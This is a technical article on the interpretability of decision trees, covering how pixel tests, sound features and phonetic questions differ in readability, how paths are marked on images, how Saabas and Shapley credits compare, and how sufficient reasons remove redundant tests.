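Kairgeldin and Carreira-Perpiñán used Fashion-MNIST to compare trees that test one feature at a time with a tree whose tests combine several features. The best one-feature-at-a-time tree from CART had 5,567 nodes and misclassified 23.4% of the test images. Their group's own training method, which improves all of a tree's tests together instead of choosing them greedily, reduced the error only to 21.8%, with 4,400 nodes, so CART's greedy search was probably not the main problem. The tree that combined features had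 only 12 leaves and an error of 11.7%.

All of these trees used 400 features from a neural network, and each feature already summarizes a patch of the image. Single-feature tests still did poorly. This supports the group's verdict on the accuracy of such trees, but it also means that low accuracy isn't specific to pixels. Higher accuracy also doesn't make a test easier to understand. The random forest's tests are just as hard to read as the single tree's, and there are far more of them.

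### What the features of a spoken letter measure

The difference between accuracy and readability is clearer in speech. In the ISOLET dataset, 150 people say the name of each letter of the alphabet twice, and each recording has 617 features. Cole and Fanty describe the design of these features in *Spoken Letter Recognition*. Their software first looks for the sonorant, the resonant part of the letter's name, such as the "ee" in T or the whole of M. It then takes measurements before, during and after the sonorant.

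Some features describe the rough outline of the sound. The software divides each of three stretches of sound (the sonorant, the 200 milliseconds before it and the 200 milliseconds after it) into eleven equal pieces. For every piece it records four quantities, including the loudness and the number of zero crossings, which is how often the sound wave changes between positive and negative. This gives 132 features. Another 352 are spectral coefficients, which measure the strength of the sound at a particular frequency and time. Others are estimates of pitch, duration, or whether the voice starts before the consonant.

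A phonetician could interpret a test on some of these features. Hissing sounds have many zero crossings, so "many zero crossings shortly after the vowel" means roughly "the letter ends in a hiss", which is true of S and X but not of L. A test on one spectral coefficient is much more like a test on one pixel. The coefficient describes one point in a spectrogram, a picture of sound with time on one axis and frequency on the other, and a vowel is recognizable only from the pattern of several such points. More than half of the 617 features are spectral coefficients.

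The sound features do have one clear advantage over pixels. Fanty and Cole call the sonorant the "temporal anchor" for most of the measurements. If a speaker starts a little later, the sonorant also starts later, so the software still measures the same part of the letter. Pixels are anchored only by the centering of the whole digit. The sonorant works as an anchor only when the software finds the right boundaries, and Cole and Fanty note that mistakes at this step affect the entire system.

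But people who train a tree on the published dataset can't benefit from this careful design. According to the dataset's documentation, *ISOLET (Isolated Letter Speech Recognition)* (Cole and Fanty, 1994), the exact order of the features "is not known". The published values are also rescaled to between −1 and 1. If a path contains the condition "feature 213 is at most 0.37", nobody can be certain whether it concerns a hiss, the pitch or a single frequency. The condition may have a clear meaning that the documentation doesn't record.

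The tree is also much less accurate than other models on this dataset. Bai and colleagues report 79.83% for a single tree and 93.68% for a random forest. The ISOLET documentation lists similar older results of 83.71% for a pruned tree and 95.83% for a neural network. It also lists 91.91% for a combination of 107 pruned trees, each of which learned a different way to divide the alphabet into two groups. These gaps are about as large as the one on MNIST, although experts designed the ISOLET features and aligned them in time. A list of the features' names would make the tree's paths easier to read but wouldn't change its predictions.

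### Decision trees with readable questions about speech

Older speech recognizers contained decision trees that people could easily read. *Tree-Based State Tying for High Accuracy Acoustic Modelling* (Young, Odell and Woodland, 1994) used them to deal with a shortage of training data. Phones, the basic sounds of speech, vary with their neighbors, so a recognizer does better with a separate model for each combination of a phone and the phones before and after it. A 20,000-word vocabulary from the *Wall Street Journal* required about 55,000 combinations, but only 18,500 of them occurred in the training recordings.

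The recognizer represents each phone as a sequence of three states, each with its own typical sound. Young and colleagues grew one decision tree for each state of each phone, to find out which combinations could share a model. The question at the root of one tree is "Is the phone on the left of the current phone a nasal?" Other questions are about whether the phone immediately to the left or right is a vowel, a fricative (such as "f" or "s") or a particular phone. Software chose greedily among 202 such questions, as CART does, but it picked the split that made the training recordings most probable. Combinations that reach the same leaf share one model of the sound.

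Because the questions have a meaning, Young and colleagues could also rank them by how useful they were to the whole system. The most useful question was whether a vowel follows. Ranking pixels this way would produce only a list of positions. Anyone who knows the phones can answer the questions, even for a combination that never occurred in the training recordings, so the recognizer can find a suitable model for that combination too.

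These advantages come with little or no loss of accuracy. Young and colleagues compared the trees with an earlier method that grouped the states by numerical similarity alone. On four test sets, the system with trees made fewer word errors on three (for example, 7.31% instead of 8.05%) and slightly more on the fourth (4.99% instead of 4.84%).

However, the input to these trees is a sequence of phones that already have names, not sound. Their output is the choice of a model, which a separate statistical calculation then compares with the recording. A path can explain why the "ee" after an "n" has the same model as the "ee" after an "m", but not why the recognizer classified a sound as an "n". So the phonetic trees don't show how to explain a prediction from raw audio, because they skip the difficult step of turning sound into named units.

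### Medium, number of features or meaning

The phonetic trees show that a decision tree in a speech system can have readable tests, so the medium alone doesn't make tests unreadable. The number of features doesn't explain it either. ISOLET has almost as many features as an MNIST image has pixels, and a phonetician could interpret a good part of them if their order were known. The 2×2 image has only four features, yet a shift of one pixel changed what its tests measured.

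The main problem is that a test is informative by itself only if its feature measures the same thing in every input and people know what that thing is. "No checking account" meets both conditions when the codebook is right. Many ISOLET features meet the first, but without their names they fail the second. Pixels fail the first condition. Everyone knows what ink at a certain position is, but that position may belong to the crossbar of one seven, the slanted stroke of another and the background of a third.

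The medium still matters indirectly, because a table's columns were usually chosen for their meaning, whereas a camera or microphone records values at fixed points, whatever is there. People can give a tree better features, as Cole and Fanty did, or richer tests. But if the tree has to use raw pixels, the meaning of each test depends on the rest of the image, which a printed list of tests leaves out.

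## Marking the pixels on the path

Path marking colors every pixel in the image that the path tests, so "pixel 406" appears as a dot in the empty middle of a zero or beside the stroke of a seven. Bai and colleagues call these dots "key pixels".

### From a pixel's number to its place

The software first runs the image down the tree and notes which pixel each test reads. It removes duplicates, because a path can test one pixel twice with different thresholds. Then it has to turn each number back into a position. In an image that is $w$ pixels wide, with numbers running row by row from 0, pixel $i$ is at

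$$\text{row} = \lfloor i/w \rfloor, \qquad \text{column} = i \bmod w,$$

where rows and columns also count from 0. Dividing 406 by 28 gives 14 with a remainder of 14, which means the fifteenth row and the fifteenth column. The software colors the pixel there, does the same for the others, and enlarges the result.

In PyXAI's *Visualization of Explanations (Without GUI)*, the user has to supply the conversion as a short function, because a table with 784 columns doesn't record how the pixels are arranged. If a file lists the pixels column by column, the formula above flips the marks across the image's diagonal. This error is easy to miss because a few scattered dots can look equally plausible either way. Redrawing the whole image with the same function is a simple check, since a flipped digit is obvious. Color images usually have three values per pixel (red, green and blue), so three features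 share one position, and a single dot can't show which of them the path tested.

In the 2×2 tree, the marks for three of the images look like this, with R for a red pixel:

```
all off     all on      diagonal stroke
R R         R R         R R
. .         R R         R R
```

The all-off image has only two marks because its path ends after two tests.

Bai and colleagues don't say how many marks their digits have. The earlier estimate of about twelve tests per path was based on the number of leaves and could be too low. Audemard and colleagues trained trees to distinguish fours from nines. The trees averaged only about 540 nodes, but the median explanation had 22 conditions even after the researchers removed tests that the prediction didn't need. The full paths can't have been shorter, so these trees must be quite unbalanced. But a path can test the same pixel more than once, so a picture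 may have fewer dots than the path has tests.

### How the rectified tree learns

Bai and colleagues demonstrated path marking on what they call a rectified decision tree. It makes predictions like any other tree but learns from different labels. The ordinary label of a seven, the hard label, gives all the weight to "seven". A stronger model, the teacher, instead gives a probability for each of the ten digits, which is the soft label. For a seven with a very short top bar, this might be 70% seven, 20% one and 10% nine. The rectified tree learns from a weighted average of the two:

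$$y_{\text{mixed}} = \alpha\, y_{\text{hard}} + (1-\alpha)\, y_{\text{soft}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$, the label in the example becomes 85% seven, 10% one and 5% nine. With $\alpha = 1$, the result is an ordinary tree.

A teacher often gives almost all the probability to one class for images it was trained on, which would make its soft labels nearly identical to the hard ones. For neural networks, Bai and colleagues therefore divided the raw scores by a "temperature" of 4 before converting them to probabilities. With only two classes, scoring 8 and 4, this would lower the higher probability from 98% to 73%. For teachers made of many trees, they split the training data into five parts and labeled each part with a teacher trained only on the other four. They did this five times and averaged the labels.

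The mixed labels change how the software grows the tree in two places. One is the impurity of a group of images. The share $p_k$ in the impurity formula is normally the proportion of images with the label $k$. Here it is the average weight of class $k$ in the mixed labels,

$$p_k = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{j \in N} y_{jk},$$

where $N$ is the group and $y_{jk}$ is the weight of class $k$ in the label of image $j$.

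The other change is to the stopping rule. An ordinary tree stops splitting a group when all its images have the same label, but mixed labels are almost never identical. The software therefore assigns each image to the class with the most weight in its mixed label, and stops splitting a group when all its images are assigned to the same class. This is always the true class if $\alpha$ is above 0.5, but with a lower $\alpha$ it can be a different class to which the teacher gives a high probability. For example, if the teacher gives a badly drawn seven a 90% probability of being a one, then with $\alpha = 0.3$ its mixed label has a weight of 63% for "one", so the software no longer splits a group just to separate this image from images of ones. This may be one reason why rectified trees usually have fewer nodes.

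Path marking doesn't depend on any of this. It works just as well on an ordinary tree, because it requires only a definite path.

### Thirty digits in red

Bai and colleagues picked three random images of each digit and colored the pixels on each image's path red. They described the key pixels as "almost the outline of the number" and concluded that the predictions deserve confidence, though they acknowledged that there is no true path to compare the marked paths with.

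This judgment rests only on looking at the thirty pictures. Bai and colleagues didn't count how many red pixels were on or near an outline, and they didn't test whether the marks help anyone understand or predict what the tree does. They also didn't mark the same images with the path pixels of an ordinary tree. That was the natural comparison for a paper about a new way to train trees, because it would have helped show whether the new training improved the pictures.

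Some of the thirty predictions were probably wrong. The rectified trees misclassified between 11% and 12% of the test images, so thirty random test images should include three or four errors, and the chance of none is about 3%. Bai and colleagues don't mention any errors. These would have been especially informative, because if the marks outline a seven just as well when the tree misclassifies it as a one, they are no reason to trust the prediction.

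The expanded 2020 version has no marked digits. Li, Bai and colleagues illustrate interpretability with the two German credit paths, marked in red on a diagram of the tree instead of on the input. They don't explain the change. They also measure interpretability by the number of paths in the whole tree, and marking a path can't reduce that number.

### What a red dot leaves out

A printed test includes a pixel, a threshold and a result, but a red dot shows only the pixel. The twelve paths in the 2×2 tree therefore produce only three sets of marks: pixels 1 and 2, pixels 1 to 3, or all four. Ten of the paths mark all four pixels. Five of those end in "yes" and five in "no", so a reader couldn't tell from the marks alone which class the tree had predicted.

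Seeing the image under the marks helps, but an opaque dot hides the brightness that the tree tested. A reader can safely assume there is ink under a dot in the middle of a thick stroke, but can't tell from the neighboring pixels whether there is ink under a dot at the edge. Transparent dots, or thin frames around the pixels, would avoid this problem.

Leaving out the threshold loses information when images have shades of gray. Pixel values in MNIST run from 0 to 255. The same dot marks a test for a value above 5, which detects even faint ink, and a test for a value above 250, which detects only the core of a stroke.

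The dots also don't show the order of the tests. Every path starts at the root, so the root's pixel must be red in all thirty pictures. The root's test divided all the training images, while the last test on a path may have divided only six. Someone looking for the features of a seven could easily give too much weight to the root's dot, which appears for every other digit too.

Finally, the dots don't show what happens on the other branch. In the all-on image, pixels 2 and 4 are both red, although only switching off pixel 4 would change the class.

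### Two colors instead of one

A second color can show the result of each test. With B (blue) for a pixel that is on and R (red) for one that is off, the three images above look different:

```
all off     all on      diagonal stroke
R R         B B         B R
. .         B B         R B
```

Each of the twelve paths now has its own picture, as would each path in any tree on black-and-white images. Any two paths split at a node that tests one pixel, and that pixel has a different color in each picture. Someone who has the tree can therefore use the picture to find the exact leaf and look up the order of the tests. Two colors may not be enough for grayscale images, because a path that tests one pixel twice can require a value between 50 and 200, which is neither ink nor blank.

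Several groups use such signed marks on MNIST, but they mark sufficient reasons, which leave out redundant tests, rather than whole paths. Audemard and colleagues use blue dots for pixels that are on and red dots for pixels that are off. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2022), in *On Computing Probabilistic Explanations for Decision Trees*, first make each pixel black or white. Their pictures show the digit in gray, with the explanation's ink pixels in white and its blank pixels in red. Red means "blank" in these pictures but "tested" in those of Bai and colleagues, so a marked image needs a legend.

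### Display tools for images and time series

PyXAI draws signed marks automatically. Blue marks a pixel that has to be white, and red marks one that has to be black. MNIST digits are white on black, so blue shows where the explanation requires ink. The documentation's example uses a model that distinguishes fours from nines by adding up the outputs of 100 trees. The explanation for one image of a four has 187 conditions. If each condition concerned a different pixel, the marks would cover almost a quarter of the image.

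According to the documentation, the model will classify an image as a four whenever the pixels marked blue are white and those marked red are black. The conditions are thresholds, so many images with gray at these pixels qualify too. But if two conditions restrict a pixel to a middle range, neither white nor black satisfies both.

PyXAI's display for time series keeps the thresholds. Its example uses the outlines of arrowheads, each converted into a curve of 251 values. The explanation for one arrowhead has 38 conditions, and the documentation says the standard display of them "is difficult to interpret". The time-series display shows the arrowhead's curve in red between two blue lines, which mark the lowest and highest values the conditions allow. Where the conditions set no limit, the blue line runs along the edge of the plot. Any curve that stays between the blue lines gets the same prediction.

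The blue lines show the merged bounds $l_j$ and $u_j$ from the path's guarantee for all features at once. A single tree's path could be drawn the same way, usually with fewer limits. For a gray image, the equivalent would be two pictures, one with the darkest permitted value of each pixel and one with the lightest. But comparing them pixel by pixel would be harder than following a band.

The band would also work for sound, such as a curve of loudness over time. In a spectrogram, the software could convert each feature number into a time and a frequency, just as it converts one into a pixel's row and column. But Bai and colleagues don't show a marked recording. They couldn't have marked the spoken letters of ISOLET reliably, because without the order of the features, the software couldn't place the marks correctly.

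### Concept trees and forests

Marking the tree diagram, as in the German credit example, can also work for images if the tests are meaningful in themselves. *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree* (2022) explains an image-recognition network with a tree that tests visual concepts taken from the network. In one example, with four classes and 15 concepts, the path for a photo of a Canada warbler is marked in blue. Its first node tests how similar the photo is to a concept that corresponds to a yellow body. A reader can check this against the photo without knowing any pixel positions. A diagram of pixel tests would have the same problem as the printed list.

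A random forest has one path per tree, so it isn't obvious what to mark. In *PyXAI*, a talk on their software, Audemard, Marquis and colleagues (2026) define the forest's direct reason as the paths of all its trees taken together. Their example has three trees and four features, and the combined paths include all four features, although two would be enough to fix the vote. *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations* (2021) points out that a direct reason can include any number of unnecessary features. A hundred paths of twelve tests each would make 1,200 tests on an image with 784 pixels. Many would repeat, but the marks would probably still cover most of the area where digits differ.

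*Explicating feature contribution using Random Forest proximity distances* (2018) describes a more selective display for a forest of 1,000 trees, which classified 97.05% of the test digits correctly. For a misclassified digit, the software flips one black-and-white pixel at a time and measures whether the image moves closer to the correct class or to the wrong one. Two images are close if they often end on the same leaf. A flip can only change these distances if at least one tree tests that pixel on the image's path, so the method effectively marks the pixels on the path with plus and minus signs. This helps find the cause of an error by showing which pixels moved the image closer to the wrong digit.

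### Marks with different weights

A simpler way to weight the marks is to follow the predicted probability down the path. For every node, the software calculates the average output for the training examples that reached it. Each test changes this average, and the pixel it reads gets the difference as its credit. If $D_i$ is the set of tests on the path that read pixel $i$, its credit is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{t \in D_i} \big(v_{\text{after } t} - v_{\text{before } t}\big),$$

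where $v$ is the average output at the node before or after the test. The root's average is called the base value. The base value plus all the credits equals the output at the leaf, and a picture can show larger credits in stronger colors.

People usually call this Saabas's method because Saabas wrote a 2014 blog post about it and the software package treeinterpreter. The software page *tree explainer* traces the idea to 2011 work on regression by Kuz'min and colleagues. *Interpreting random forest classification models using a feature contribution method* (2013) extended it to classification.

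Suppose that each pixel in a 2×2 image is independent and equally likely to be on or off. The tree classifies five of the sixteen possible images as "yes", so the base value is 0.3125. In the all-on image, pixel 1 is on, which raises the probability of "yes" to 0.5 because the class now depends only on pixel 4. The tests on pixels 2 and 3 leave it at 0.5, and pixel 4 raises it to 1. The credits are therefore 0.1875, 0, 0 and 0.5. Unlike the red dots, these credits distinguish the two pixels that changed the probability from the two that didn't.

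Credits can also be negative. If pixel 1 is off and the others are on, the probability first falls from 0.3125 to 0.125, then rises to 0.25, 0.5 and 1. Pixel 1 has a credit of −0.1875, so it counts against the class that the tree predicts. The sign of a credit shows whether the pixel counts for or against the class, not whether the pixel is ink or blank, and a picture that used red and blue for both would be confusing.

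### The objection to Saabas's method

In *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018) object that these credits depend on the order of the tests. They give two small trees that predict a risk from fever and cough, with all combinations equally common. In tree A, the risk is 80 for someone with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Tree B adds 10 to the risk of anyone with a cough, so cough matters more. But for a patient with both symptoms, cough's credit falls from 40 to 25, because tree A tests cough last and tree B tests it first.

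The 2×2 example has the same problem. In the smaller equivalent tree, which tests pixel 4 first, pixel 4 gets a credit of 0.3125 and pixel 1 gets 0.375, so the two pixels swap places in the ranking.

Later tests often get too much credit. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) shows this with classes that require several features together, all of which should count equally. If a class requires twelve independent pixels to be on, the last test gets a credit of 0.5 and the first gets 1/4096. In a picture, only the last few dots would be visible. Credit is probably less uneven in digit trees, because greedy software puts informative tests near the root, but it could still partly reflect depth.

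The solution that Lundberg and colleagues propose is to average over all possible orders. Starting with no known pixels, the software reveals them one at a time and credits each with the resulting change in the expected output. The average credit is the pixel's Shapley value, a concept from game theory:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M!}\sum_{R}\Big(f(P_i^R \cup \{i\}) - f(P_i^R)\Big).$$

Here $M$ is the number of pixels, $R$ runs over all orders, $P_i^R$ is the set of pixels before $i$ in that order, and $f(S)$ is the expected output when only the pixels in $S$ are known.

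Four pixels have 24 orders. The order 1, 2, 3, 4 gives the same credits as Saabas's method on the larger tree. The order 2, 3, 4, 1 gives 0.0625 to pixel 2, 0.125 to pixel 3, 0.5 to pixel 4 and nothing to pixel 1. Averaging all 24 gives the last row of this table:

| Credits for the all-on image | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saabas, larger tree | 0.1875 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
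| Saabas, smaller tree | 0.375 | not tested | not tested | 0.3125 |
| Shapley values, either tree | 0.141 | 0.057 | 0.057 | 0.432 |

Each row adds up to 0.6875, the difference between the base value and 1.

Calculating Shapley values directly is impossible for an MNIST image because its pixels have about $10^{236}$ subsets. Lundberg and colleagues developed TreeSHAP, an algorithm that sends all the subsets down the tree together and tracks the proportion of subsets of each size that reaches each leaf. The time for one tree grows with the number of leaves times the square of the depth. TreeSHAP took 0.08 seconds to explain one prediction of a model with 1,000 trees of depth 10 and 100 features.

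### Replies and remaining problems

Saabas had already recognized part of the problem in a follow-up post, *Random forest interpretation* (2016). For a tree in which the first test leaves the expected value at 0.5 and the next one settles the prediction, Saabas writes that giving all the credit to the later feature is "clearly wrong", and proposes crediting all the features on the path up to that point jointly. In the larger 2×2 tree, the final 0.5 would then be credited to all four pixels together. This is more accurate but hard to draw, since a joint credit has no single place in the image. Lundberg and colleagues also offer a way to divide credit among pairs of features, which has the same drawback.

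Lundberg and colleagues concede that the two methods give the same result in one special case, an infinite number of random, fully grown trees with yes-or-no features. In their experiments, Saabas's method also became a better approximation as the number of trees increased. This helps with large forests, but not with a single tree, which tests features in one fixed order.

Another argument for path-based credits is simplicity. *From global to local MDI variable importances for random forests* (2021) analyzes a related method, which credits features with the reduction in impurity along the path. Like Saabas's method, it is much simpler and faster than TreeSHAP, but it generally lacks some of the properties of Shapley values. However, TreeSHAP should be fast enough for one digit and one tree.

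Lundberg and colleagues also asked 34 online workers to divide the 60-point increase in risk in tree A between fever and cough. The most popular answer was an equal split, which is what Shapley values give. Fewer people gave the larger share to fever, the first test, and fewer still gave it to cough, as Saabas's method does. This supports equal credit when two features are both required, but the participants saw a tree with two named symptoms, not a picture with dozens of shaded pixels.

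Shapley values can give credit to pixels that are not on the path, which Saabas's method avoids. In the smaller 2×2 tree, pixels 2 and 3 each get 0.057, although the software never reads them for the all-on image. They get credit because they could have mattered if pixel 1 had been off. A picture of the Shapley values therefore shows how much each pixel influences the tree's predictions in general, starting from this image, but not which pixels the tree tested. Plain marks do show the path, and Saabas's credits could be added as shading.

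Neither kind of weight preserves the path's guarantee. PyXAI's developers criticize SHAP and similar methods because two inputs can share an explanation but have different predictions. Shading also makes it tempting to leave out the faintest marks, which can break the guarantee even when those marks have zero credit. Suppose a tree predicts "yes" when pixels 1 and 2 are either both on or both off. Testing pixel 1 first leaves the probability at 0.5, so Saabas's method gives it no credit, but without its mark, the marked pixels no longer determine the prediction.

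## Removing marks that the prediction does not need

A mark can be safely removed only if the remaining marked pixels still determine the prediction. For the all-on image in the 2×2 tree, two of the four marks can be removed. The tests on pixels 2 and 3 are redundant because the class is "yes" whenever pixels 1 and 4 are on. A set of feature values is a sufficient reason if it determines the prediction and would no longer do so if any value were removed. Some authors call it a prime-implicant explanation or an abductive explanation.

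For an input $v$ with class $c$, a set $S$ of features is a sufficient reason if

$$\text{for every input } x:\quad \big(x_i = v_i \ \text{ for all } i \in S\big)\ \Rightarrow\ \text{prediction}(x) = c,$$

and if this stops being true as soon as any feature leaves $S$.

For features with many possible values, the exact value $v_i$ would be narrower than necessary, so Izza and colleagues keep the path's bounds instead. On the 20-year-old defendant's merged path, "no juvenile crimes" is redundant because the tree also predicts "yes" for a defendant with the same age and priors who has a juvenile crime. Dropping this condition also keeps readers from thinking that the lack of juvenile crimes is a reason to expect another offense, which would be strange.

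One of the remaining conditions, "two or three priors", is still narrower than it has to be. The tree also predicts "yes" for defendants with more than three, so "two or more" would be enough. Izza and colleagues leave this kind of widening to future work, but *Logic for Explainable AI* (Darwiche, 2023) describes a "general reason" that includes it. In Darwiche's example, a tree predicts "yes" for a 42-year-old with a body mass index of 28. The general reason is that the person is either at least 18 with an index of at least 27, or at least 40 with an index of at least 25. In a gray image, widening could change "brighter than 200" to "brighter than 50", but the mark would stay on the same pixel.

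### Dropping one test at a time

Software can find a sufficient reason by trying to drop each pixel on the path in turn. It frees the pixel, letting it take any value, and searches the tree for a leaf with a different class that some image could still reach. The search follows both branches at a node that tests a free pixel, but only the branch that fits the path at a node that tests one of the remaining pixels. If the search finds such a leaf, the pixel goes back into the explanation; otherwise, it stays free.

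For the all-on image and the larger 2×2 tree, starting with the root's pixel gives:

| Pixel to free | Pixels still fixed | Can the class become "no"? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2, 3, 4 | no | drop pixel 1 |
| 2 | 3, 4 | yes, if 1 and 2 are off | keep pixel 2 |
| 3 | 2, 4 | yes, if 1 and 3 are off | keep pixel 3 |
| 4 | 2, 3 | yes, if 4 is off | keep pixel 4 |

The result is pixels 2, 3 and 4. Starting from the other end of the path, the software has to keep pixel 4, can drop 3 and 2, and then has to keep 1. Both results are sufficient reasons, and they have only one pixel in common. With B for a pixel that is on, the pictures are:

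```
path        one reason    another reason
B B         B .           . B
B B         . B           B B
```

Of the 24 possible orders, 16 lead to the two-pixel reason and 8 to the three-pixel one. The diagonal stroke has only one sufficient reason, that pixels 1 and 4 are on. Its two red marks for blank pixels disappear, leaving only the stroke.

The software needs to try freeing each pixel only once, because if freeing a pixel makes another class possible now, it will still do so after the software has freed more pixels.

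The search is also fast. Each attempt to remove a mark visits each node at most once, so the total time grows at most with the number of nodes times the number of features. Izza and colleagues needed 70 seconds on average to train a tree with one of their tools, and 0.06 seconds to remove the redundancy from it. An earlier paper, *On Explaining Decision Trees* (Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva, 2020), gave an even faster check for whether a path has any redundant test. The check starts at the last test and searches only the branches that leave the path, so it visits each node about once in total.

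This works because each leaf of a tree has a single list of conditions, and one pass through the tree can compare all the lists with the image. A random forest has no such lists for its majority vote. Ji and Darwiche (2026) write in *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* that the methods that can handle the most trees translate the forest into logic and pass it to a general-purpose solver.

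### Why the smallest reason is hard to find

The procedure always ends with a sufficient reason, but not always with the smallest one, as the three-pixel result shows. Finding the smallest is a different kind of problem. The larger 2×2 tree has seven "no" leaves, and an explanation of the all-on image has to rule out all of them. The path to the first requires pixels 1 and 2 to be off, so keeping either of these pixels on rules it out. Another requires pixel 1 off, pixel 2 on and pixel 3 off, which conflicts with the image at pixels 1 and 3. A third differs from the image only at pixel 4, so pixel 4 has to stay. It rules out the other four leaves too. This leaves three lists:

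$$\{4\},\quad \{1,2\},\quad \{1,3\}.$$

A sufficient reason contains at least one pixel from every list, and removing any of its pixels would leave some list with none. Each list is also a minimal set of pixels that can be changed to flip the prediction. Every sufficient reason includes pixel 4, plus either pixel 1, which is in both remaining lists, or pixels 2 and 3, which are in one each.

The best choice is obvious with three lists but not with hundreds, because choosing a pixel that covers many lists may leave others that need many more pixels. No known method quickly finds the smallest set of pixels that covers every list in every case. This is the minimum hitting set problem, which is NP-hard in general. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding a smallest sufficient reason for a tree is also NP-hard, so restricting the problem to lists that come from trees does not remove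 the difficulty.

The difficulty seems to matter little in practice. Audemard and colleagues used an optimization solver to find smallest reasons and compared them with the reasons found by dropping one test at a time. The median size was the same for 11 of the 12 datasets in their main table. For the twelfth, it was 13 with the solver and 14 with dropping tests.

### How much of a path is redundant

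Izza and colleagues prove that a path can have any number of redundant tests. In a pixel version of their example, the class is "yes" if at least one of $m$ pixels is on. A tree has to check the pixels one after another until it finds one that is on. If only the last pixel is on, the path has $m$ tests, although that pixel alone determines the prediction. Testing the pixels in a different order only changes which image has this path. With 28×28 pixels, 783 of the 784 marks would be redundant.

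Only one of the $2^m$ possible images follows that path, however, and half of them reach a leaf after the first test, so this example does not show how often redundancy occurs in real trees. Izza and colleagues trained trees on 67 public datasets with two tools. With the tool from the company Interpretable AI, which was limited to six tests per path, an average of 32.1% of a tree's paths had at least one redundant test. With ITI, which grew deeper trees, the average was 46.9%. These paths covered an average of 20.1% of the possible inputs in the Interpretable AI trees and 37.7% in the ITI trees, and as much as 98% in one tree.

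The share of redundant paths varies widely between datasets. Among the trees with at most six tests per path, 86% of the paths were redundant for a dataset about cars, compared with 1% for printed letters (26 classes) and none of the 61 paths for digits drawn with a pen (ten classes). With so many classes, freeing a feature probably almost always makes some leaf with a different class reachable, so the test has to stay. A tree for all ten MNIST digits might therefore have less redundancy than a tree that separates only two of them.

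The most striking examples come from deep trees. In ITI's tree for the Adult census data, a path with 16 tests shrank to five features, and in a tree for thyroid patients, a path with 40 tests shrank to five or six. But these figures compare tests with features. The Adult data has only 14 features, so some of the 16 tests must repeat a feature, and merging would have removed those repeats anyway.

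A smaller tree doesn't solve the problem. Izza and colleagues examined published trees from software that searches for the best small tree instead of splitting greedily. In the trees that this software made for two tic-tac-toe experiments, six of the eight paths were redundant. One path checks five squares of the board for an x. It finds one at the top right and one at the bottom right, and none in the other three squares. The two squares with an x fix the prediction by themselves. With R for a square without an x, the marks are:

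```
path         sufficient reason
R . B        . . B
. R .        . . .
R . B        . . B
```

The smaller 2×2 tree has the same weakness, although no tree for this class could have fewer tests, since the class depends on all four pixels. If pixels 1 and 2 are both off, the class is "no" regardless of pixel 4. Because pixel 4 is at the root, it is on every path, including those where its value makes no difference. Three of this tree's five paths contain a redundant test, compared with eleven of twelve in the larger tree.

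Izza and colleagues also list 24 example trees from textbooks, surveys and other publications, each with at least one redundant path. In the first tree in Breiman and colleagues' 1984 book on CART, two of the four paths are redundant. The list isn't exhaustive, so it doesn't give a rate for textbook trees in general. Because these trees are small, most of their redundant paths have only one unnecessary test, which a reader would hardly notice. With digits, paths have more tests and can be shortened in more ways.

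### Millions of reasons for one digit

Audemard and colleagues trained trees to tell threes from eights, as well as fours from nines. They grew ten CART trees for each pair and explained up to 100 test images per tree. The table also includes their trees for the COMPAS data on criminal defendants.

| | 4 or 9 | 3 or 8 | COMPAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of nodes | 540 | 507 | 1,230 |
| Accuracy | 95.5% | 96.1% | 66.0% |
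| Tests in a sufficient reason, median | 22 | 19 | 6 |
| Tests in a sufficient reason, maximum | 30 | 28 | 14 |
| Number of sufficient reasons, median | 7,392,384 | 14,849,376 | 16 |
| Number of sufficient reasons, maximum | 7.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.7 × 10¹³ | 444 |

The digit trees have fewer than half as many nodes as the COMPAS trees, but a typical digit has millions of sufficient reasons, while a typical defendant has 16. The count can also be large for data other than images, and it exceeded 10²⁵ for at least one person in the Adult data.

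The paper's table omits the original path lengths, so it is unclear how many marks the reduction removed. A path that shrank to 22 tests could have had 23 or 60. The 22 tests might also concern fewer than 22 pixels, because the trees treat each threshold on a pixel as a separate yes-or-no feature.

Audemard and colleagues show a digit that has 482,185,073,664 sufficient reasons. Looking at all of them, one per second, would take about 15,000 years. The number gets this large because choices multiply. The all-on image offers a single choice, between pixel 1 and the pair of pixels 2 and 3. An image with 39 independent choices between two options would have $2^{39}$ sufficient reasons, or about 550 billion. Audemard and colleagues prove that the number can grow exponentially with the number of features, even in shallow trees. Considering only the smallest reasons leaves fewer, but there can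 still be too many to look at. A typical three or eight had 32 of them, and some images of fours and nines had more than 10,000.

The marks in a single picture are correct, in that any image with the same values at those pixels gets the same class. But an unmarked pixel may still matter, because it could be in millions of other reasons. Audemard and colleagues show two reasons for the digit that has 482 billion reasons, and their marks differ at many pixels. Two people who each saw a different one of these pictures would probably form different ideas of how the tree recognizes the digit.

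Which sufficient reason the software finds often depends on the arbitrary order in which it tries to drop pixels. A developer could use this order to make the pictures look better. If the software tries to drop blank pixels first, more of the remaining marks will tend to be on ink, and the result may look more like the outline of the digit. Every such picture would be a correct sufficient reason, but the improvement would come from the developer's choice of order, with no change to the tree.

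### Summarizing all the reasons at once

Software can mark the necessary features instead of picking one sufficient reason. A feature is necessary if it occurs in every sufficient reason for the prediction, and relevant if it occurs in at least one. In the all-on image, all four pixels are relevant, but only pixel 4 is necessary. For a typical four or nine, Audemard and colleagues found 9 necessary tests and 91 relevant ones, out of an average of 268 different tests in the tree.

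The software can find these features without listing the reasons. A yes-or-no feature is necessary exactly when changing it alone changes the class, which the software can check by running the changed input through the tree. It is relevant exactly when it appears in one of the shortened lists of conflicts with other leaves, such as $\{1,2\}$ above. The time for each check grows at most with the square of the tree's size, or with its size times the number of features.

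*On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (Darwiche and Ji, 2022) gives an example that shows why necessary features are worth knowing. A classifier admits Luna, an applicant to a study program who passed the entrance exam, has good grades and work experience, and comes from a rich hometown. There are four sufficient reasons for the decision, each with three features. The hometown is in all four, so Luna would have been rejected if her hometown were not rich. A reader who saw only one reason, such as the exam, the grades and the hometown, could not tell that the hometown was necessary.

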